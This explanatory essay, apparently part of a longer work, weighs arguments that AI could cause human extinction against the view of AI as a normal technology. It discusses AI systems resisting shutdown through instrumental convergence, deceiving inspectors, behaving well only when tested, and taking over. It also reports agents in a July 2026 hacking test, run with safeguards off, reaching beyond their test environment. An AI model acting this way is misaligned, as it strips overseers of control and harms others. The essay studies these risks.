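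The modern version of the djinnee is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips and which consumes everything on Earth, including people, as raw material. In his letter, Pinker lists it first among the scenarios he calls preposterous. In earlier remarks, reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he had argued that a system that pursued one goal while oblivious to every other would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent one and give it power.

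It is reasonable to expect companies to try to build AI systems with many goals, since nobody sells a product with only one and current models already learn to balance many instructions. But the argument that AI could be dangerous doesn't depend on a system having a single goal. A system could balance a dozen goals skillfully and still be dangerous if human welfare wasn't one of them or counted for too little.

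Pinker's charge of stupidity is also hard to reconcile with what he wrote on Aaronson's blog, that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent and has to come from outside the system. If so, a machine that ignores human welfare has a bad goal, and its intelligence does not protect us. Believers in the takeover argument call this view the orthogonality thesis, meaning that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. The journalist Carl Franzen hopes that a sufficiently intelligent AI would value humanity, but he can be right only if this thesis is false.

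An intelligent system would probably understand what its makers meant by their instructions, as Pinker could argue. Today's models can already explain why people don't want to be turned into paperclips. The difficulty is getting a system to act on that understanding when another action would score better.

Even people who share the fear disagree here. In *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Shapira interviews Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on how to avoid power-seeking by AI. Turner still shares many of Shapira's concerns about doom, but he believes that technical alignment research is going better than expected. If he is right, "can't yet" in the third premise may soon stop being true, but that would have to happen before someone builds a system capable of taking over.

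### Why shutdown gets in the way

A small calculation shows how instrumental convergence works. Suppose an AI system can end up in one of four states, one of which is being switched off and three of which require it to stay on. If its goal ranks the states at random, each has a one in four chance of ranking first, so three-quarters of possible goals give the system a reason to stay on, even though none of them is about survival. With 99 states that require staying on, the share rises to 99 per cent. Money, computing power and access to other machines are useful for the same reason, because they make more outcomes possible.

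According to the argument from instrumental convergence, a system with no desire for power might still acquire some as a means to an end, much as a person with no love of money might need a great deal of it to build a hospital. Pinker objects in his letter, as IT之家 summarises it, that doom scenarios are based on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. In the ArtsJournal remarks he calls this a fallacy and says that the two traits just happened to occur together in *Homo sapiens*. He is right about the people who think a machine will be power-hungry simply because it is clever, but instrumental convergence doesn't depend on that assumption.

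One reader made this complaint in a discussion of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* and wondered whether Pinker had never read about instrumental convergence. Pinker seems to have known of the idea, because the same reader recalls a podcast debate in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained it to him. Pinker still thought afterward that people worried about AI were projecting a "will to power" onto software.

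A better objection is that developers don't choose goals at random. They select for helpful behaviour, and they can reward a system for accepting correction and shutdown, which researchers call corrigibility. Three-quarters of random goals may favour staying on, but that is weak evidence about the goals a careful developer produces. The incentive also depends on the task. An agent translating a page gains nothing from seizing a data centre, and trying to would probably get it shut down before it finished. The incentive is much stronger for a system with a large, open-ended aim and years to pursue it, such as running a company at the greatest possible profit. Instrumental convergence therefore shows that indifference to people isn't safe by default. Whether training can reliably produce an exception is the same question the third premise raised.

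### Taking control, with no second attempt

An AI could be better than people at most tasks and still be unable to overpower them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state which gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence could put itself at the head of all the others, and that the AI might take that place if it escaped the state's control. They also report doubts about whether such an advantage is attainable. Some analysts worry that AI might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles and so neutralise its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

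In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan gives a different reason for doubt. He expects many AI systems to compete in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre, which would keep any one of them from taking control of the future. This is a serious objection to scenarios about a single machine, but it is less reassuring if the competing systems share a flaw, as copies of one model would, or if people can't keep up as the systems compete with one another. Narayanan himself sees a small chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by 2050, though he doesn't count this as doom.

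Pinker's answer of 23 November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), begins with the worst ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In that ending, an AI called Consensus-1 waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment. It brings cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. In mid-2030, finding the remaining people an impediment, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker emphasises that Alexander takes this possibility seriously, having put the chance of AI extinguishing humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker also mocks the forecast's title, since 2027 was then about six weeks away. The forecast had given 2027 as the most likely year, with medians somewhat later, but the extinction in its scenario comes three years after 2027.

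A story as specific as this one is easy to ridicule because every added detail makes it less probable, but the general claim is harder to ridicule. A beginner playing a grandmaster should expect to lose, even if he can't say how. But chess players start with the same pieces, whereas people start with nearly all the resources, including the power stations, chip factories, armies and off switches. An AI system would first have to acquire such resources, or people would have to hand them over, which may be easier. Rendall and colleagues note that a state losing ground to its rivals might be tempted to automate even its nuclear decisions.

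The last part of the premise is that nobody gets a second attempt. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by investigating crashes, but a permanent loss of control over AI would leave no one in a position to investigate and try again. *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the situation to nuclear power stations that become more profitable as operators enrich their uranium further, until at some unknown level of enrichment the fuel ignites the atmosphere and kills everyone. In this analogy, half a dozen companies are enriching as fast as they can, and each would rather take part than watch.

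The analogy captures the incentive well, since every step is profitable except the last and nobody knows which step that is. The supplement contrasts this with biology, where no investors are spending tens of billions of dollars to develop superviruses. But the analogy also assumes that nothing alarming happens below the threshold. If less capable systems fail in smaller versions of the same way, as the July break-in suggests they sometimes do, people get warnings and some chance to learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires the final failure to differ enough from the smaller ones that those lessons don't carry over. That is plausible, because a system that can't win has reasons to behave that disappear once it can, but it is very hard to demonstrate in advance.

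### What the premises would establish

If all five premises are true, building a far more capable system with present methods could cause an existential catastrophe, because people could permanently lose control. The premises don't establish when this would happen, how likely it is, or that everyone would die. To conclude that everyone would die, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to assume that such a system would almost certainly seek control and succeed, that nobody would find better methods in time, and that the system's aims would be incompatible with human survival.

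Tests could settle some of this. Testers can measure, task by task, whether AI outdoes people, and watch agents over long periods to see whether their goals stay within the assigned task. They can also give a system a chance to avoid shutdown, without encouraging this in its instructions, and count how often it does so. If well-trained systems often avoided shutdown, that would be strong evidence that developers can't yet specify goals reliably and that instrumental convergence applies to real models. Good behaviour would be weaker evidence against these claims, because a system might behave well only because it recognised the test. Researchers could rule this out only by learning to read a model's goals from its internal workings.

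The final premise is the hardest to test, because nobody can safely run a full test. Testers can check separately for the abilities a system would need, such as breaking into other machines, copying itself to them and staying there unnoticed. A system that lacks one of these abilities may be unable to take over for now, but having them all would not show that it could defeat a government that was trying to stop it.

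### Danger without any goals

Another argument for exceptional danger would hold even if most of the takeover argument failed. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* sets out the reasoning that some technologies other than AI would threaten humanity if somebody developed them, and that AI will make them much faster to develop and much easier to access. On this argument, AI creates an existential risk even if every AI system does exactly what its user asks.

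In the simplest version of the argument, AI brings forward dangerous inventions such as engineered plagues, leaving society less time to prepare for each one. The counterargument is that AI also brings forward the protections. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that the same AI that could help someone design a deadly virus could help others quickly develop a vaccine, or even a universal vaccine against all such threats. A ban might therefore block the protections as well as the dangers.

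This is right about invention but too optimistic about delivery. After designing a vaccine, people still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions, while a virus spreads by itself. *Persuasion* adds that the danger from engineered viruses is just as real without AI, but this overlooks the additional people who might be able to make one with AI's help.

Another version concerns what Bostrom has called a vulnerable world, in which some invention gives small groups enormous destructive power without giving anyone else a matching defence. AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear how much AI raises the chance of this, and that many other technologies also speed up invention. A further version concerns accidents. Even if nobody intends harm, having more very powerful technologies gives people more chances to make a fatal mistake with one.

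The most interesting version of the argument is that AI agents could replace the people whose cooperation large projects have always needed. This need has been a handicap for anyone planning a genocide, because most people won't work on one and some who learn of it will try to stop it. With AI agents, a few people could carry out a project that used to need thousands, without relying on workers who might refuse, resign or tell the police. Earlier machines also replaced workers, but they still needed engineers and operators who could change their minds. AI Impacts notes that the argument doesn't establish how strong this effect is. The strength depends on how much of a destructive project is thinking and typing, which agents could take over, and how much is obtaining materials and handling them in a laboratory.

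All these versions treat AI as a tool, so the machine's goals are irrelevant and Pinker's objections to doom scenarios don't apply. He accepts much of the danger. According to IT之家, he takes seriously the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate restraints, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. The two arguments call for different precautions. Making a model obedient would help against takeover, but it would also make the model more useful to a terrorist. The developer has to guard against misuse by making the model refuse some people or by denying them access to it.

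### Copies, speed and successors

Three further properties of AI strengthen both arguments, and each has some precedent. The clearest precedent is for copying, since viruses copy themselves and computer worms have done so since the 1980s. AI would add the copying of skilled work. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train an engineer, but once a model can do an engineer's job, a company can run as many copies as it has chips for. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems could become far more numerous than people this way, as well as more capable. Copies also repeat one another's mistakes, because a hidden flaw in the model is almost certainly present in every copy, whereas thousands of human engineers are unlikely to share one.

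An AI agent can make a long series of decisions that nobody worked out beforehand, and finish before its supervisor has read the first of them. Earlier technologies were also fast. Trading software buys and sells shares faster than any person can follow, and a ballistic missile leaves a president minutes to decide, but people worked out beforehand what those machines would do. It is doubtful that the wider world would speed up as much as AI agents. Rendall and colleagues cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's forecast of a century's technological progress in a decade, but also sceptics who reply that even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it changes anything.

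The third property is that AI can help build its own successors. If AI systems help engineers build better AI, and the better AI helps even more with the next generation, progress could become self-reinforcing. Researchers call the extreme case an intelligence explosion. This feedback loop could work through better software, better chips, or more chip factories.

AI that speeds up AI research would cause runaway progress only if research speed grew faster from one generation to the next than the amount of research required. Suppose the first generation takes twelve months to build, and each one doubles the speed of research. If every generation needs the same amount of work, the next ones take six months, three months and so on, and even an endless series would take no more than two years in total. If each generation needs twice as much work as the last, every one takes twelve months and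 progress doesn't run away. If each needs three times as much, they take twelve months, then eighteen, then twenty-seven, so progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster.

So AI can do a lot of AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of the loop have arguably begun, because coding agents already do so much of the engineering, but they also refer readers to the philosopher David Thorstad's case against the whole idea. Newport dismisses it as something futurists have been peddling since the 1960s and a way to avoid technical detail. An idea's age isn't evidence against it, and researchers can now measure the technical details. But his complaint is fair against anyone who assumes that each generation will take the same amount of work, since no law guarantees this.

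People have long used tools to make better tools, and engineers have designed each generation of computer chips with software running on the previous one. But people still decided what to build and checked the result. A loop in which AI makes those decisions would have no real precedent, and it would make the third premise harder to reject. If developers can't verify the goals of a system they trained themselves, they will have even more trouble verifying the goals of one trained by that system.

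## Why do some researchers treat AI as an ordinary technology?

An intelligence explosion would take place in data centres. The size and speed of its effects elsewhere would depend on people finding uses for the new systems, paying for them and reorganising their work around them. This took decades with electricity, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect it to take decades with AI too. They argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, two weeks after the "AI 2027" forecast.

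### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor make three claims when they call AI a normal technology. They describe present AI as a tool that people control. They predict that AI will change society gradually, for as far ahead as anyone can usefully look, and that people will stay in charge of it. They also argue that governments should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, without drastic interventions. A reader can accept one claim and reject another, for example by agreeing that today's AI is a tool but expecting its successors to be something else, or by expecting slow change but still wanting strict licensing.

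Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, points out that the researchers who call AI a normal technology never called it boring or unimportant, and that they group it with electricity, the car and the internet. They expect AI to become far more capable than it is now, and they worry about inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press. But when the "AI 2027" team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look pretty much like 2025.

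They describe what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities. They also leave out military AI because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures. That is a large omission, since putting a machine in control of weapons is one obvious way to give it power.

### A speed limit at every stage

The prediction is based on the idea that a laboratory result passes through several stages before it changes society. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example. Large language models are a method, an AI code editor is a product that uses it, and individuals who build simple apps with the editor are early adopters. In the last stage, adaptation, habits, organisations and laws change to suit the technology.

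Methods improve more slowly than the number of research papers suggests, because researchers crowd around popular ideas. For decades, the field neglected neural networks, which all the leading models now depend on. This is the weakest part of the argument, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on it, because they argue that the later limits would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Turning a method into a product takes longer when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in hours, could lose any number of practice games without consequence. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. But they took over two decades, because developers could not let them practise freely on public roads. Exam results don't show this gap between a method and a working product.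 GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, which rewards recall, but much of a lawyer's work calls for judgement that no exam measures well.

Adoption then takes time because people have to learn when a product helps and when it misleads. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion, because a company can offer a feature to hundreds of millions of people in a day and most of them may ignore it. Adaptation is slower still, because it often requires many people to change together. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious.

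Failures make people more cautious about using AI where lives are at stake. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Its training inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the model had partly learned to detect cases that doctors already suspected.

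AI can also be adopted without having the effect people expected. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. One leading hospital isn't enough to tell what will happen to a whole profession, but Hinton has withdrawn his prediction.

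### Why factories took forty years

Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. According to the economist Paul David, whose account Narayanan and Kapoor follow, electric power spread widely for nearly forty years afterwards but barely raised measured productivity.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove the machines through long overhead shafts and belts. The machines had to stand where the shafts ran, regardless of the order of the work. Many owners who switched to electricity put a big motor where the steam engine had been. They gained little, because the building, the shafts and the working day stayed the same. The large gains came once owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory as a production line. That required new buildings, new ways of controlling the process, and workers with more freedom to act, whom owners had to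 hire and train differently. Firms had to work this out by experiment, one industry at a time.

Existing procedures can limit the gains from AI in offices, much as the overhead shaft limited the gains from electricity in factories. Suppose a legal case takes 100 days, ten of which are spent drafting documents. An AI system that drafts instantly would shorten the case by only a tenth, however capable it is, because the other 90 days are spent waiting for the court and the other side. Larger gains would require changing how the court works.

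The factory case shows that a technology can work well and still take decades to have much effect. It doesn't show that AI will take as long. Factory owners had to write off buildings that had years of use left, whereas a law firm can subscribe to a model in an afternoon. The case also concerns benefits rather than harms. A factory had to reorganise to profit from electricity, but a criminal who wants to break into a factory's computers needs only a tool that works. Slow diffusion is therefore a much better reason to doubt sudden mass unemployment than to doubt sudden harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate argument about harm.

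### Capable is not the same as powerful

Narayanan and Kapoor start from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People who fear an AI takeover reason that as a system becomes more capable it will gain power, and that power will let it escape control. They mostly doubt that anyone can break the link between capability and power, so they try to ensure that a powerful system would have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can guarantee a system's aims, but they think society can stop even very capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

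These researchers draw their evidence from human history. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools have made them able to alter the planet's climate. AI is another such tool, so they think the fair comparison is between an AI system alone and people using AI. They don't think the AI system alone would be more intelligent in any useful sense, except at a few tasks, such as chess, where speed decides the result.

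This works only as long as people have comparable AI that is on their side, and copies of the system that has gone wrong may not be.

The practical half of the argument is stronger. Engineers have many options between trusting a model completely and having a person approve every action, though discussions of control often skip them. People who must approve every action tend to end up approving things unread. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices. The company can use several safeguards that don't require the agent to be honest. It can give the agent access to only one account, following a principle that security engineers call least privilege. It can also delay each payment for a day so that staff can reverse it, have a simpler program flag unusual recipients, and stop all payments automatically when the daily total passes a limit.

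The same reasoning applies to misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email can't detect whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so Narayanan and Kapoor trust email filters more than refusals by the model.

Such controls work by limiting an AI agent's power, and a company has to keep those limits even when loosening them would save money. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to help. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they admit that the market did not reward caution in social media, because it is hard to prove that a particular product caused a particular harm. Some uses of AI will probably resemble self-driving cars in this respect, and others social media.

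The July break-in at Hugging Face challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise mainly when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, because those agents did their damage from a test environment. They could reply that a test connected to other people's computers is already a kind of deployment, and a poorly controlled one. That is reasonable, but a rule covering only released products would not have applied to the incident.

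### What would prove them wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor make some predictions that could be proved wrong. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An experiment in which a chatbot talks people into giving a £20 bonus to charity doesn't test the second prediction, since people often give to charity anyway.

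Rapid adoption in high-stakes work would also count against these researchers' view, because regulators might then be unable to intervene in time. They call the adoption rate of new applications a key metric to track. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they concede that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They still doubt that this would produce superintelligence, because a system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design.

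A single new model, whether brilliant or disappointing, would not count for or against these researchers' thesis. They found it strange that the lukewarm reception of GPT-5 in 2025 won them readers, since they had never claimed that progress would stall. Their position is consistent but slow to test, and they even describe its core as almost tautological to those who share it. Their tests of ability also miss some of what people fear, since a system could be mediocre at forecasting elections and still be excellent at breaking into computers.

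Alexander disputes the forecasting prediction. In the passage the guide quotes, he argues that evolution on the African savannah never selected for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think humans have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never meant a biological limit. They think that elections depend heavily on chance, and that a trained team with good data can already predict them almost as well as chance allows. Actual forecasting results can settle this disagreement better than either argument.

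### Slow change that is still different in kind

A 2026 essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts much of what these researchers say about slow institutions but rejects their conclusion. It argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies and therefore normal. Something can arrive slowly and still be different in kind. Farming, for example, took thousands of years to spread and changed almost everything about how people live.

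The author also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor chose convenient comparisons. They compare AI's spread with that of the personal computer, an expensive machine, when search engines and smartphones are closer matches and spread in years rather than decades. Electricity may also be the wrong comparison, since it gave people more power to carry out their decisions, while AI can take over some of the deciding. The point about smartphones is fair, but the one about electricity is harder to settle because it is a claim about what AI will become, and Narayanan and Kapoor openly assume that old patterns will continue unless specific evidence shows otherwise.

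AI agents pose a more concrete problem for this view because they can skip some of the barriers that slowed earlier technologies. Electric motors required new factories, but an agent can use the browser, forms and email that an office already has, so a firm could give it a clerk's tasks without redesigning anything. It can also write the software that connects it to the firm's other systems, which used to be a slow and costly part of adoption.

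In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they were wrong to dismiss the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias. High prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet before they relied on it, but new AI capabilities reach everyone at once. However, they think this has made diffusion only slightly faster.

Agents seem to remove technical barriers more than social ones. A hospital still has to know who is liable when an agent gets a dose wrong, and much of what its staff know is not written down. Programming has fewer of these obstacles, since a programmer can often test the result within minutes, so fast adoption there is weak evidence that medicine will adopt agents quickly. However, a malicious or malfunctioning agent could cause harm even if no hospital adopts it.

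### What they say in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their position on policy. Their May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, responds to a writer who agrees with them that AI's economic effects so far look like those of a normal general-purpose technology. But he thinks that AI's emergent abilities, which create risks in hacking and biology, set it apart from earlier technologies and justify "extraordinary" measures, including restrictions on what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor lay out the downsides of such measures and argue instead for resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

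The essay also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a Harvard institute with which both men are affiliated, quotes their remark that "getting our policy act together is hard, but important". This admission exposes a weakness in their argument, because if AI is safe to treat as normal only when governments prepare well, governments' poor record of preparation is a reason for concern. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the two men's policy conclusions may be correct anyway, because it is especially dangerous for defenders to slow down when a technology is this abnormal.

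### Distraction and human frailty

Many sceptics of existential risk have no theory of diffusion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three sceptical arguments that often appear in the press and examines them premise by premise. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the group isn't neutral, but it sets out its reasoning clearly enough to check.

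According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy. It supposedly does this by feeding hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the debate, and turning companies and politicians towards the distant future. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. Investment in generative AI did soar in 2023, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. One governor's choices are weak evidence, though, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. Even if warnings of extinction did distract from present harms, they could still be true.

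According to the argument from human frailty, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human carelessness, ignorance or malice. On this view, there are already good reasons to work on those failings, so there is little need to study machine takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers who each act responsibly could still produce something dangerous together. A defender can call that a collective failing, but then every technological disaster comes from human frailty and the premise is no longer informative. The conclusion doesn't follow either, because people may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. Still, the argument is a good reason to fix ordinary carelessness first where that is easy.

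### Many chances to stop

Much of the case for monitoring AI in use depends on some version of the checkpoints argument. Its proponents accept that superintelligence may be possible and may have goals that conflict with human ones. But they argue that before such a system could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it gain access to weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to switch it off. They think people could refuse at any of these points.

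Steven Pinker argues that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that an AI system would have a reason to preserve people because it would need them to supply its power and chips, much as people need plants to supply oxygen. Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off. He has since called AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.

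Safeguards compound, just as doubts about the takeover argument do. If a dangerous system has to get past five checkpoints and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of failing, all five fail about once in 400 cases. But if a single cause can defeat every checkpoint, the chance of disaster could be close to 30 per cent. A system that deceives all its inspectors would be such a cause, as would a race that makes every company hurry.

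Swoboda and colleagues put little trust in checkpoints that come after superintelligence exists, because such a system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, use hacking to get what they refused to give it, and store copies of itself in many places. These abilities follow from the definition of superintelligence, so the argument doesn't cover systems that fall short of it. Real systems will probably be very good at some things and poor at others for a time, and an excellent hacker that can't yet keep a power station running still depends on people. Checkpoints could be most useful in that period, if it lasts long enough.

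The argument holds only if small failures come before the fatal one and resemble it. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with a factory. Such failures expose a system that takes orders too literally, but not one that behaves well until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this second possibility as an engineering problem, and they expect defenders to have the advantage because defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect deception. Swoboda and colleagues are less hopeful because the tools for examining a model can give plausible but misleading explanations.

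People also have to recognise the warnings. Models sometimes gain abilities that their developers didn't predict, and experts can disagree about the same event, as Coxon and LeCun did over the July break-in. A checkpoint that depends on consensus may therefore take effect too late. One with a threshold agreed in advance has a better chance of working in time, because people don't have to settle their disagreement first.

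People who notice a problem must then still be able to act without sacrificing more than they are willing to. An off switch is of little use once people depend on AI as they do on a power grid. This dependence can grow through thousands of sensible decisions without anyone choosing to give up control, so people may realise only afterwards that they have lost the chance to intervene.

Finally, everyone who could build the dangerous system must hold back, or someone must be able to make them. Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading laboratory joined the pause requested in the 2023 letter. By September 2026 the heads of several leading companies were calling for a slower pace, which makes agreement more plausible, although their calls are not binding. Some checkpoints don't need agreement. A bank can deny an AI agent access to its payment system whatever any AI company decides. This makes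 the bank safer, but it doesn't stop a laboratory elsewhere from building the next system.

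## Has AI in 2025 and 2026 behaved like an ordinary technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly and people to stay in charge of it. People who fear an AI takeover expect capable systems to pursue goals in ways nobody approved. The events of 2025 and 2026 can support both views, because AI can spread slowly through the economy while its abilities grow fast and its agents misbehave.

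### Spread

The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to a Census Bureau survey. At that pace, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years. That is faster than electric power spread through factories, but still gradual. The share includes both firms that occasionally draft an advertisement with a chatbot and firms that have reorganised their work around AI agents.

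The results are mixed even in programming, where AI meets fewer obstacles than in most work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. The theory of slow diffusion predicts this pattern, and a plausible reason for it is that somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it.

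The evidence so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor on the economy. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because only a small number of OpenAI's own staff used the model that did most of the damage in July 2026.

### Ability

To measure a model's ability, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the model's time horizon. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019.

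GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes doesn't mean that it could replace someone for an afternoon, because a worker who failed half of all assignments would not keep the job. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The trend is steep up to early 2026, but the chart can't show whether it continued after that.

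The ability to carry out cyberattacks matters most for the incidents below. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. But the simulated company had no staff defending it and no software monitoring its machines for intruders, so the test could not show whether AI agents could get into a real company that was defending itself. That became clear soon afterwards, with the July attack.

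The evidence on biology is much less alarming, though also older. In a randomised trial published in 2026, novices attempted laboratory work with AI help, which made no statistically significant difference to the trial's main measure of success. This is the most direct evidence on whether AI makes a beginner dangerous, because participants had to do the work rather than answer questions about it. It suggests that good explanations are a poor substitute for practical experience. However, the models dated from mid-2025, and a null result can't exclude a modest benefit. The trial also didn't test how much AI helps trained biologists, who already have the practical skills.

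### The encryption scare

Over Thanksgiving weekend in 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA, a type of encryption that protects online banking and much else. Elon Musk wrote that he had heard this "from a few people". Metz writes in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that nobody has found a practical way to break RSA.

Anthropic's actual result was much narrower. On 30 November it released four theoretical papers that it had produced with unreleased Claude models, along with machine-checked proofs. The main paper concerns ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in very many dimensions. The paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems asymptotically faster than earlier methods, meaning that it is faster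 once the keys are large enough.

"Large enough" can mean very large. In an invented example, a method that needs a million times *n*² steps is faster than one that needs *n*³ steps only when *n* exceeds a million. Anthropic says its method is still dramatically slower than existing ones for keys of the size people use. Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer who helped review the work, told ITPro (*Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall well short of what the attack requires.

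The specialists were still impressed. One independent reviewer told NPR that the result came as a surprise "as a theoretical matter" (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which 21 cryptographers had formed during the rumours, expects others to improve the attack soon. Anthropic says the work lowers its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice that both standards use, but that the other three papers raise its confidence in a plainer kind.

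On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners of national security systems to move to quantum-resistant encryption faster. Some investors took this as a hint of something worse. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reported that one of them speculated that a laboratory had found a quicker way to break older encryption on ordinary computers. The American government said the same day that recent advances in AI posed no immediate, widespread threat to existing encryption. A day later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described the NSA's advice as discussing a threat to some systems "currently in use", without naming them. There is a more ordinary explanation for the advice, though that vague wording could keep the rumour alive. The review group points out that a quantum computer could break today's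 systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs, so delay would be riskier even if the new standards proved imperfect.

Encryption does not fit the theory of slow diffusion well. A practical attack on a common standard would endanger everyone relying on that standard as soon as somebody could run the attack, but the repair would have to spread gradually, like any other technology. The NCSC wants organisations to complete their move to the new standards by 2035, and the NSA warns that some devices may need new hardware.

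The institutions coped fairly well this time. Anthropic gave drafts to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing, and independent experts had an assessment ready within hours. Anthropic communicated less well with the public. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why the company had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left outsiders to reassure people, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

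### What the agents were supposed to do

The July attack on Hugging Face began with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag, which proves that it succeeded. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to learn how capable its models were at their most dangerous. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

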